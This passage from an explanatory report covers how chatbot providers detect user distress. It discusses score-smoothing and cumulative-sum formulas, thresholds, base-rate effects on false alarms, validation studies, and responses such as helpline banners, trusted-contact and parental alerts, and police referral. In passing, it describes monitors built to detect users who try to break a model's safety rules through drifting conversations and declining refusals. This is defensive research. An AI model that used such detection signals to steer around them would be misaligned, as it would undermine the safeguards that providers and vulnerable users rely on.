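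| Token probabilities, as in GAUGE | The assistant's probabilities for emotional words | 2–3% more running time | Ready when the reply is complete | Scores empathy as risk and misses slang |
| Activation probe | The model's activations | Very little if the model is already running | Almost none | Flags harmless text that sounds harmful and misses figurative language |

### Combining scores over time

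Suppose a monitor scores each message from 0 (no sign of risk) to 1 (an unmistakable sign), and five successive messages score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The user is steadily getting worse, but if the monitor flags only messages that score 0.6 or more, it won't flag any of them.

Two standard ways to combine scores come from industrial quality control, where engineers use them to detect small shifts, as JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains. *Smoothing* mixes each new score, x_t, with the previous estimate:

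s_t = a·x_t + (1 − a)·s_(t−1)

The weight a sets how quickly the estimate follows new messages. A *cumulative sum* adds up the amount by which each score exceeds an allowance, k, and never falls below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

With a = 0.4, k = 0.2 and both estimates starting from zero, the results are:

| Message | Score | Smoothed estimate | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
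| 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the cumulative sum fires at the fifth message. The smoothed estimate reaches only 0.36. Corll points out that a weighted average can never exceed its highest input score, however many messages there are. Smoothing is such an average, so if no single message reaches 0.6, the smoothed estimate won't either.

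This sensitivity makes the cumulative sum prone to false alarms in long conversations. For example, someone who is grieving for a parent but is in no danger might write about the loss at length, with each message scoring 0.25. Each message adds 0.05 to the sum, so the monitor fires at the tenth. The smoothed estimate never rises above 0.25.

Smoothing would distinguish these two users if the developer lowered its threshold to 0.3. The monitor would then fire at the fifth message of the worsening conversation and never in the grieving one. The developer could instead raise the allowance in the cumulative sum to 0.25. This would stop the false alarm, but the sum for the worsening conversation would reach only 0.45 by the fifth message, and the monitor would have to wait for another message. The better method depends on whether the state becomes more worrying the longer it lasts. Mild reliance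 on an assistant may be worrying if it lasts for months, whereas ten sad messages are not much more alarming than five.

Setting the allowance also requires deciding what counts as normal. *SafeDream* (2026), which uses a cumulative sum to detect attempts to break a model's safety rules, sets the allowance at the average score for benign conversations. In a general-purpose assistant, many of those conversations would be about code or recipes, and a grieving person's ordinary messages would score higher. *SafeDream* also cites a proof that the cumulative sum gives the shortest possible detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. That proof assumes that successive scores are independent, which is doubtful for messages from the same person in the same mood.

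Akpinar and colleagues analysed 705 conversations from a study of delusions and found that after the assistant gave a reply that encouraged attachment, its next reply was about seven times as likely as average to do the same. Some of this increase may reflect differences between conversations. If a few conversations are full of such replies and most have none, one such reply makes another likely even if nothing builds up within a conversation. Either way, several flags in a row are weaker evidence than the same number of independent flags.

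Neither formula helps with the traveller who asks about a bridge twenty messages after a despairing remark. If the remark scores 0.5 and the messages about trains and hotels score zero, the cumulative sum is back at zero after two of them, and the smoothed estimate is below 0.00001 by the time the traveller mentions the bridge. Corll's own formula keeps the highest score so far and adds to it for repeated signs, so the remark would still count. A language model that reads the whole transcript might also connect the remark to the question about the bridge.

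### Memory within and between sessions

Mind Companion smooths a client's emotion scores on two timescales. After each statement, a language model scores the client from 0 to 1 on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. "Nobody cares about me" might score 0.6 for sadness and 0.3 for fear. These scores are the *instant state*, and the *session state* is a smoothed version of them, with a weight of 0.6 on the newest statement. When the session ends, the system mixes the session state into a *long-term state* with a weight of 0.4, and the next session starts from the result.

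Because of these weights, the session state and long-term state reflect less of the client's history than their names suggest. The last three statements account for 94% of the session state, so the long-term state mostly records how each session ended. A client could spend an hour in despair, exchange a few polite remarks before leaving and start the next session with little sign of that despair in these scores. The system also keeps other records that a therapist can read, including facts about the client and recurring psychological patterns.

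Mind Companion measures the user only through words. Clients speak to the avatar, but the system converts their speech to text before analysing it and so loses their tone of voice. The analysis takes about two seconds and runs while the assistant is already replying, so its results inform only the next reply. The crisis classifier takes only the current statement as input, so a slow decline in the session state would not trigger it.

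The published experiments don't test this tracking. Kamber and colleagues took 320 emotional moments from 45 real therapy sessions and had three models write replies. Eleven mental health professionals then compared a sample of GPT-5.2's replies with what the therapists had said, rating the model 5.30 out of 7 and the therapists 3.52. The gap is large, but it applies only to isolated written replies, and the researchers state that they did not assess the accuracy of the analysis or the safety of the system. The study also doesn't show whether using three emotional states works better than using one.

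### Thresholds and time to detection

The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework of Mishra and colleagues comes with much more testing, though its purpose is to detect misuse. It tracks three signals:

- **Drift** is the difference in meaning between the user's opening purpose and a summary of the conversation now.
- **Disclosure** is the amount of sensitive information the assistant has revealed about particular people, places or organisations.
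- **Falling refusals** means that the assistant has been refusing less often over the last few turns.

All three describe the conversation, so they would work poorly for tracking a user's state. A student's shift from coursework to hopelessness would register as drift, but so would a shift from coursework to football. Someone who talks about suicidal thoughts from the first message to the last would show hardly any drift.

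The researchers tested the framework on conversations of eight user turns, half of them harmless but on matching topics. A weighted sum of the three signals did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.60). A small neural network that updates a summary of the conversation at every turn reached 0.99. When the researchers paraphrased the templates behind the conversations and repeated the process, the network's score fell to 0.83, which suggests that it had partly learned the templates' wording. A version trained to ignore differences between types of misuse scored 0.92 both times. But when the researchers left one type out of training, both versions often ranked its conversations worse than chance. Similarly, a monitor that has learned the signs of suicidal distress may be unable to detect mania.

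The network's inputs include the number of turns so far and the length of each reply. Session length could be a real sign of dependence, but Mishra and colleagues show how it can mislead. In an older dataset, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a system could get a perfect score by counting turns. To prevent this, they gave all their own conversations the same number of turns and penalised the network for relying on length.

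Because an early flag is more useful than a late one for a person in danger, Mishra and colleagues report *time-to-detect*. They describe it in one place as a delay to minimise, but in their results it is the number of turns left when the score first crosses the threshold, so higher is better. On the original conversations, the first network flagged danger with an average of 1.8 turns left out of eight. The version trained to ignore types of misuse did so with 3.7 left, but it also flagged 29% of the harmless conversations, compared with under 1% for the first. Any monitor can flag danger earlier if its developer accepts more false alarms, so time-to-detect means little without the false-alarm rate.

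A monitor that ranks conversations well can still fail, because it acts on a threshold, and a threshold that works on one set of conversations may not work on another. The first network ranked human-written attacks well above ordinary chats, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it detected only 21% of those attacks at the threshold the researchers had chosen on synthetic conversations. The thresholds for the harmful-request probes did not transfer between datasets either.

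In a further test with five types of misuse, the version trained to ignore those types flagged every ordinary chat at a threshold of 0.476. At 0.492 it flagged none of 1,000 and still caught all the synthetic attacks in the test. Mishra and colleagues recommend the higher setting for deployment. That setting looks fragile, because the two thresholds differ by only 0.016 and a small change in how people write could shift scores by that much.

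The framework isn't clearly faster than processing the whole transcript. Llama Guard processed an eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds, while computing the framework's signals took 73 milliseconds for each new turn in a conversation of that length. That time rose to 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn conversation because the code reprocesses the whole conversation at each turn.

A developer can make a single threshold less abrupt by adding a middle zone below it. When *SafeDream*'s cumulative sum is high but still below the alarm level, the system runs an analysis that takes more compute before deciding. A distress monitor could likewise call a transcript reader only in doubtful cases.

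### Lowering the estimate

Both formulas lower the estimate when the scores fall, sometimes too quickly. In the worked example, the cumulative sum was 0.6 when it triggered the flag. If the next message is about dinner and scores zero, the sum drops to 0.4 and the flag clears, though nothing suggests that the user feels better.

Mishra and colleagues recommend *hysteresis*, which means requiring a sustained period of low risk before clearing a flag. For example, a monitor might raise a flag when the sum reaches 0.5 and clear it only after the sum has stayed at zero for ten messages. They propose this to stop users who deliberately stay just below the threshold, but report no test of it. For distress, the justification is instead that people often change the subject after saying something painful.

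If a monitor waits too long to lower its estimate of risk, it will treat a conversation that has recovered like one that is still getting worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found four patterns in 810 simulated conversations with vulnerable users. In one, the chatbot's concerning behaviour rose and then declined. In the others, it stayed low, built up gradually, or rose early and remained high. These patterns describe the chatbot, and real users may follow different ones.

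Message scores alone can't show whether a quieter user has recovered or has stopped talking about the problem. In Mind Companion, after a crisis flag, the most serious kind, the client can't resume until a clinician has reviewed the case. After a less serious "unsafe to interact" flag, the client may continue, and the system assesses each new statement afresh. The developer of a consumer assistant with millions of users would struggle to arrange a clinician's review for every flag. It could instead keep the highest score, as Corll does, and let it expire after a set time. OpenAI's safety summaries are also temporary.

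## How accurate is detection when few users are at risk?

Suppose a monitor reads 100 conversations and ten of the users are in distress. It flags nine of those ten, along with three users who are fine. Its *sensitivity*, the share of users in distress that it flags, is nine out of ten, or 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of other users that it leaves unflagged, is 87 out of 90, or about 97%. Someone who has to act on a flag will care more about the *positive predictive value*, the share of flags that are correct, which here is nine out of 12, or 75%.

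Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common true cases are as well as on the monitor's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of users in distress and one in 30 of the others. If it read 10,000 conversations and only ten users were in distress, it would flag nine of them and about 333 of the others, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

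### How rare the cases are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three states:

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure includes only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that even 0.15% of 900 million weekly users would be about 1.35 million people.

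OpenAI warns that these conversations are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can significantly change the results. For example, if the detection system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who weren't at risk, those errors alone would come to about 0.1% of all users, or two-thirds of the 0.15% reported for suicidal planning. In the post, OpenAI doesn't report the system's error rates or whether it corrected for them. The true figure could also be higher than 0.15%, because the system may miss people.

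The company expects its estimates to change as its definitions and methods improve, and says later figures may not be comparable. It also acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of true cases.

### The base-rate calculation

If p is the share of users who are true cases, then:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

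If 0.15% of one million users are true cases, there are 1,500 true cases. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1,350 of them, along with 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only about 12% of its flags are therefore correct. The table compares this monitor with a more specific one, and with the same monitor followed by a human reviewer who has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

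| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity | 99% specificity, then a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,215 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 999 | 499 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 57% | 71% |
| True cases missed | 10% | 10% | 19% |

Raising specificity from 99% by less than one percentage point increases the share of flags that are correct from 12% to 57%. Keeping specificity at 99% and making sensitivity perfect would increase that share only to 13%. The false alarm rate matters most because almost all the users being monitored are not at risk.

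The reviewer further increases the share of flags that are correct, but also dismisses 135 people who were at risk. The monitor never flagged another 150, so 285 of the 1,500 people at risk are missed. The reviewer also has to read 11,335 conversations for every million users.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a conversation the monitor got wrong than any other. That is doubtful, because both read the same text, and the false flags are the harmless conversations that look most like distress. If the reviewer cleared only 80% of these, 1,997 false flags would remain and only 38% of confirmed flags would be correct. However, the true cases that the monitor catches are probably the clearer ones, so the reviewer might wrongly dismiss fewer than 10% of them.

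### What validation studies have measured

Real conversations with confirmed cases are rare and private, so researchers often test monitors on invented ones. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) tests a monitor called ASTRA, which uses a version of GPT-5 to label eight kinds of risky behaviour in a whole transcript. Four are the user's, such as indicating thoughts of self-harm, and four are an AI therapist's.

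Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 conversations of roughly 15 to 60 turns. They were instructed to make about half the risky behaviours subtle, such as a user describing life as pointless. A clinician and a research assistant then independently labelled every transcript, and a third rater settled their disagreements. The raters used the same written definitions as ASTRA, which probably made agreement easier.

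ASTRA's accuracy, the share of all its labels that were correct, was 0.90 or higher in every category, but its sensitivity ranged from 0.55 to 1.00. The lowest sensitivity was for rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks by the AI therapist, in the second batch of 50 transcripts. This result doesn't measure how well ASTRA detects a user's state, but it shows that accuracy can be high even when a system misses many cases. The published rates imply that ASTRA missed five of the 11 transcripts containing such remarks and raised no false alarms on the other 39, so it was right about 45 of 50 transcripts, an accuracy of 0.90.

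Accuracy is even less informative when cases are rarer. At OpenAI's estimated rate of suicidal planning, a monitor that never flagged anyone would be 99.85% accurate.

ASTRA did best on user self-harm, the category closest to the concern here, where its labels matched the raters' on all 100 transcripts. However, the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 0.84 for sensitivity and 0.95 for specificity. At that specificity, a monitor would wrongly flag almost 50,000 of the million users in the example above, and even if it caught every true case, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

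Ruling this out would require a much larger test. By a common rule of thumb, if a monitor makes no errors in n trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. To show a specificity of at least 99.9%, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Szoke cautions that the results do not show that ASTRA is ready for real-world use.

Invented test sets also tend to contain a much higher share of cases than ordinary traffic. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 0.967 and a specificity of 0.978 for suicide, and 87.5% of the filter's suicide flags were correct. These figures imply that about one test message in seven was a suicide case. If 0.15% of messages were suicide cases and the error rates stayed the same, about 6% of the flags would be correct.

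*Beyond Simulations*, a study by the makers of the mental-health app Ash, tested detection on real conversations. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated systems' results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used as a judge had flagged all six and five others, giving it a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%. At a prevalence of 0.15% instead of 1%, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 15%. With only six cases, the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

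That judge was an auditing tool, and the app's live safety classifier did less well. Across 20,000 conversations, the classifier missed 80 cases that the judge flagged and clinicians confirmed. It caught 456 other conversations that the judge flagged, but clinicians did not review those. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the true cases that the judge flagged, which is the share if all 456 were true cases. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the assistant itself provided crisis resources.

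False alarms can also force a developer to change a threshold, as happened in the audit. The researchers ran the judge four times on each conversation. At first, clinicians reviewed any conversation that the judge flagged at least once and the classifier missed. Only 45 of these 276 conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the reviewing took more time than the team could sustain. The researchers then required three flags out of four, and clinicians confirmed 35 of 68 conversations. The stricter rule presumably missed some true cases, but the published figures do not show how many.

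*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compares a language model with a set of rules for checking the replies of mental-health chatbots. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. The language model gave identical answers across three runs, but some were wrong. Its rate of false crisis alarms was 28.4%, compared with 48.1% for the rules. It also marked a crisis resource as needed in 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. Small changes to a monitor's instructions could therefore change its error rates considerably.

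### Indirect language, concern for others and differences between groups

An overall error rate can hide which kinds of message a monitor handles badly. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested detection on 516 English posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels: no sign of personal risk, passive thoughts such as wishing not to exist, active thoughts with signs such as access to means, and a past or imminent attempt. The lowest level includes posts by people worried about someone else.

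The study compared OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for self-harm content, with language models that followed the psychiatrist's written criteria. It used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. On the lowest level, the moderation service scored about 0.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79. A monitor built on the moderation scores could easily flag a worried friend as a person in crisis.

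Passive thoughts were the hardest level for every method to identify, with F1 scores between 0.15 and 0.32. One version of the moderation baseline classified 21 of the 54 posts in this group as attempts. These errors matter because passive thoughts call for conversation and planning, while an attempt is an emergency.

The comparison probably favours the language models, because the psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the models' instructions. OpenAI built the moderation service to detect self-harm content, not to grade its severity, and the researchers set the score cutoffs between severity levels by hand. They also did not test chatbot conversations.

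Evidence from chats with general assistants is less detailed. Common Sense Media (2025) worked with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The assistants had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. According to Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025), the assistants tended to offer physical explanations and were easily distracted. Like the study by Peart and colleagues, this test measured what the assistants wrote, so a separate monitor might have noticed more.

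Fiction can cause false alarms, and role play may have caused some in the replies from Replika. Flagging fiction is not a false alarm if the monitor is designed to cover it, as Anthropic's banner is.

Language and culture could affect error rates too. Krishnan and colleagues tested only English, and Szoke suggests that a limited grasp of cultural nuance may explain ASTRA's weaker results on inappropriate remarks. An average could hide a large difference between groups. Suppose the monitor in the worked example has 99% specificity for most users but 98% for the tenth of users who write in a language it handles badly. Its overall specificity would still be 98.9%, but harmless users in the smaller group would be twice as likely to be falsely flagged, and only about 6% of that group's flags would be correct.

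Even with equal error rates, flags could be more reliable for some groups than for others. If true cases were twice as common among younger users, about 21% of the same monitor's flags would be correct for them, compared with 12% for everyone else. To measure such differences, a developer needs enough confirmed cases in each group. The random sample from Ash contained six cases in total, far too few to divide by language or age.

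### What counts as a true case

All of these figures depend on what the label means. It could refer to talk about suicide, present distress or future suicidal behaviour, and a person may fit one of these descriptions but not the others. A researcher may write about suicide without being distressed, and most people who have suicidal thoughts do not go on to die by suicide.

Tests of monitors mostly measure whether the system agrees with a person who has read the same text. Krishnan and colleagues state that what their benchmark measures "is not suicide risk", because the psychiatrist saw only one post, with no interview, history or knowledge of what happened next. High scores on such a test do not show that a monitor can predict behaviour.

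Even a perfect detector of suicidal talk would be a weak predictor of suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies in which clinicians or researchers had recorded whether people expressed suicidal thoughts. Of those who later died by suicide, 41% had expressed such thoughts when assessed (22% outside psychiatric settings). Of those who had expressed them, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of about nine years (0.3% outside psychiatric settings). Results varied greatly between studies, so these averages are rough.

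Algorithms that use much more information have not solved the problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies, most of which drew on health records, insurance claims or official registers. In studies that followed a group of people over time, the algorithms identified 45% of those who died by suicide, with 95% specificity, but 6% of the people they flagged died by suicide. The reviewers rated only three of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

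In the general population, the same kind of algorithm would be right far less often. Spittal and colleagues found that a high-risk result multiplied the odds of suicide by up to about ten. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a tenfold increase would put the risk among people flagged at about one in 1,000, so about 99.9% of them would not die by suicide that year.

The review also shows that study design can make a predictor look more accurate than it is. For self-harm treated in hospital, sensitivity was 82% in studies that selected people with and without the outcome and compared them, but 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Tests of chat monitors that deliberately include many clear cases could similarly overstate accuracy.

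Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. A reasonable counterargument is that even a weak predictor can identify a group in which risk is concentrated. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Within 90 days, 5.4% of these patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. Offering all of them a follow-up call might be worthwhile, but admitting all of them to hospital would be very hard to justify. *Suicide prediction models* (2019) reviews the tools and criticisms that they have no clinical value. It calls the existing tools suboptimal but leaves open whether they can improve.

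Chat transcripts may contain signs that health records lack. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who discussed her struggles with ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide. Her family and therapist did not know how serious those struggles were. Her case is a reason to study prediction from conversations, but it does not show that a monitor would predict suicide better than existing tools.

Detecting present distress is easier than predicting suicide, and a monitor that only detects distress can still be useful. If someone writes that they want to die, offering support is appropriate even if they would never have acted on it. Developers should therefore describe a flag as a sign of distress in the conversation, not as a prediction of what the person will do.

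### Error rates of deployed monitors

Of the deployed systems discussed here, Ash has the most informative published figures. However, its developer took part in the research, and the full error rates apply to the auditing judge. Grow Therapy reported fewer needless interruptions but gave no numbers. OpenAI published estimates of distress among ChatGPT users, but not the sensitivity or specificity of the system that produced them. Anthropic says it prefers false alarms to missed cases, but this doesn't show how often its banner system makes either error.

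Outsiders can test a deployed monitor by pretending to be at risk. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers used more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parent accounts and talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The parent accounts received no alerts. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour, and that OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, after an employee reviews the flag. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests.

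OpenAI disputes the result, saying that alerts may take hours to become active after accounts are linked and that most of the testing may have finished before then (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

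If alerts had been active on 12 accounts and the tests were independent, getting no alerts would suggest that the whole process catches fewer than about one in four such conversations in time. The dispute over whether alerts were active makes even this rough estimate unreliable. A missing alert also doesn't show whether the classifier missed the conversation, a reviewer dismissed the flag or the notification was late.

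Tests like this can find missed cases but can't measure false alarms. Measuring false alarms requires a large sample of ordinary conversations, which only the provider has. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), Tom Siegel, the institute's director, said the institute hopes OpenAI will share company data and work with outside researchers.

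## What should happen after a monitor detects risk?

The provider has to decide in advance what happens when the monitor flags a user. The choice matters because most flags can be wrong, as in the earlier worked example, where only 12% were correct. Showing a helpline after every flag takes a few seconds of a wrongly flagged user's time, while sending a police officer to the user's door after every flag does a lot of damage.

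### Matching the threshold to the action

Let p be the probability that a flagged person really is at risk, B the good an action does for someone at risk, and C the harm it does to someone who isn't. On average, the action is worth taking when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

Nobody can measure B and C precisely, but invented values show how the rule works. If a helpline banner helps a person at risk 100 times as much as it harms a person who is fine, the provider should show it whenever p is above about 1%. If telling a relative helps only three times as much as it harms, p has to be above 25%. A flag that is right 12% of the time would then justify the banner but not the message to the relative. In the same example, adding a human reviewer raised the figure to 71%, which would justify both.

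Responding to a correctly detected risk can do more harm than good. If a teenager is suicidal because a parent is violent, alerting that parent may make things worse. Changing the monitor's detection threshold can't fix this, because the detection was correct.

The benefit of intervening can also be enormous, which makes the threshold very low. Suppose that preventing a mass shooting does at least 1,000 times as much good as a needless police visit does harm. Under the rule, a referral is then justified whenever p exceeds 0.1%, or about 999 needless visits for each real case. If a referral would prevent the attack only one time in ten, the threshold is still only about 1%. Police forces would struggle to take so many weak reports seriously, and users who expected to be reported might stop confiding in the assistant. A higher threshold for a more intrusive action is therefore a sensible default,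 but a large enough possible harm can justify a lower one.

The table lists the main actions from mildest to most intrusive. The last column gives the thresholds this reasoning suggests, not any provider's published policy.

| Action | Who decides | Cost of a false alarm | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Software | One click to dismiss it | Low |
| Digital safety plan | Software offers it and the user chooses | A few minutes at most | Low, and useful before a crisis |
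| Break reminder | Software, after long use | An interruption | Low |
| Human review | Software selects the conversation and staff read it | A stranger reads private messages | Moderate |
| Notice to a chosen contact | Reviewers, if the user has opted in | Worry, embarrassment and perhaps a strained friendship | High |
| Notice to a parent | Reviewers, if the accounts are linked | The same, plus possible conflict or danger at home | High |
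| Account ban | Reviewers applying the usage rules | Loss of the service until an appeal succeeds | High, with clear evidence of a broken rule |
| Police referral | Staff, after a deeper investigation | A frightening visit or even an arrest | Very high, unless the possible harm is extreme |

### Banners, safety plans and break reminders

Anthropic's banner now offers the list of crisis helplines and a digital safety plan from Koko, a non-profit that builds free, anonymous mental health tools. The plan takes users about five minutes to write and covers their warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Users can ignore both without any consequences for their account.

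Even a minor false alarm becomes a nuisance when repeated. After showing the banner, Anthropic does not show it again for about two hours. Someone whose condition worsens during that time will not see a second banner. Claude can still suggest crisis resources in its replies, so the pause is riskiest when Claude is also responding badly.

Anthropic advises making a safety plan when "feeling a little steadier", but the banner offering one appears when a conversation touches on distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so some people who see it will be in no condition to make a plan. Offering the plan again on a calmer day might work better, and the provider could do so without a very confident estimate of risk, since the offer would barely burden the user.

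Break reminders need even less information about the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions that ChatGPT may, in some situations, suggest stepping away after extended use. Usage time alone does not distinguish someone who has spent five hours fixing a spreadsheet from someone who has spent five hours awake and frightened. A reminder is harmless to the first person, but it might help the second stop dwelling on their fears, or it might feel like being sent away. A provider that wants to reduce dependence would do better to combine usage time with an estimate of how the person is doing.

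### Human review

A person usually reviews a case before any of the more serious actions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations for possible violence. They review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to assess the level of risk.

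Human review reduces the number of false alarms that reach families or the police. But it is also an intervention, because a stranger reads messages the user may have thought private. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. If a reviewer dismisses the flag, the user may never learn that anyone read their messages, and so can't complain about the false alarm as they might about an unwanted banner.

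The number of reviewers also limits how low the threshold can go. At ChatGPT's scale of roughly 900 million weekly users, the monitor in the worked example would send about ten million people's conversations for review every week, more than a small team could read. A provider may have to set its threshold by how many cases its staff can handle, even if a lower one would do more good.

### Notifying a trusted contact

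OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. It lets adult users choose someone for the company to notify if they may be at serious risk of self-harm. The process has five steps:

1. The user nominates one adult in ChatGPT's settings, such as a friend, relative or carer.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays inactive until they do.
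3. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a brief email, text message or in-app notification. It explains in general terms that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in and links to guidance on sensitive conversations. It includes no chat details or transcript.

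The user consents before any crisis, and the warning gives them a chance to speak to the contact themselves. Users can also remove the contact at any time, so someone who now regrets consenting could do so after seeing the warning. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether removing the contact during the review stops the notice.

Leaving out the transcript protects the user, but the contact then cannot tell a real crisis from, say, a misunderstood short story. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. The one-hour target is quick for a human decision but may be too long for someone in immediate danger, so the notice can only supplement crisis resources that appear at once.

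A bigger limitation is that the feature does nothing for people who haven't set it up. In September 2026, NPR reported that its reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users they checked with had never received a prompt about Trusted Contact. A colleague then created a new account and saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice conversations and that adoption had been good, but it gave no figures. The company also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user's typed messages show suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

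Accurate detection would lose most of its benefit if few users had a contact to notify. Suppose one in 20 users at risk has a contact, and the monitor and reviewer together catch 81% of cases, as in the worked example. The system would then notify a contact for only about 4% of users at risk. Perfect detection would raise that to 5%, while doubling the share of users with a contact would instead raise it to 8%.

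The people who opt in may also be those who need the feature least. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her organisation's peer support groups had wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. But these people already talk to others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said that people who had never done so might be more reluctant, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency, which OpenAI could do during sign-up.

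### Notifying parents

By default, parents can't read the conversations of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company may notify them in rare cases where its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. It shares only the information that parents "or emergency responders" need to protect the teenager. The wording allows for involving emergency services, although OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at that time.

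Adults can choose who is told about a crisis, but a teenager's notice goes to their parents. In most families, a parent is probably the right person to know. If the teenager's distress comes from abuse, or from a secret the parents would punish, a notice could be dangerous even without any chat details. A reviewer who sees signs of either needs an alternative, such as a child protection service. But parents can remove dangerous objects, stay with their child and arrange care, which a helpline cannot do, so withholding a notice is hard to defend when the signs of a crisis are serious and nothing suggests danger at home.

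The speed and reliability of parental alerts also matter. Common Sense Media's testers reported receiving no alerts from new linked accounts, a result that OpenAI disputes. In October 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts beyond self-harm. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, parents may also receive one when OpenAI suspends a teenager's account for violence-related violations.

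### Banning accounts and calling the police

OpenAI bans users who break its rules on violence. It may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, but a wrongly banned user may lose access to months of work while waiting for the result.

A ban is a poor response to distress because it removes whatever support the person was getting and prevents further monitoring. Banning someone who is planning violence takes away a tool without warning anyone or addressing the person's intention. As part of the October changes, OpenAI said ChatGPT would be able to end serious conversations automatically, and that repeated episodes could lead to a temporary suspension. These measures are stronger than a refusal but less severe than a ban. However, ending a conversation has the same weakness as a ban if the person is in crisis and nobody else has been alerted.

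Police referral has the most serious consequences. OpenAI's threshold for it in 2025 was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it avoided over-enforcement because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

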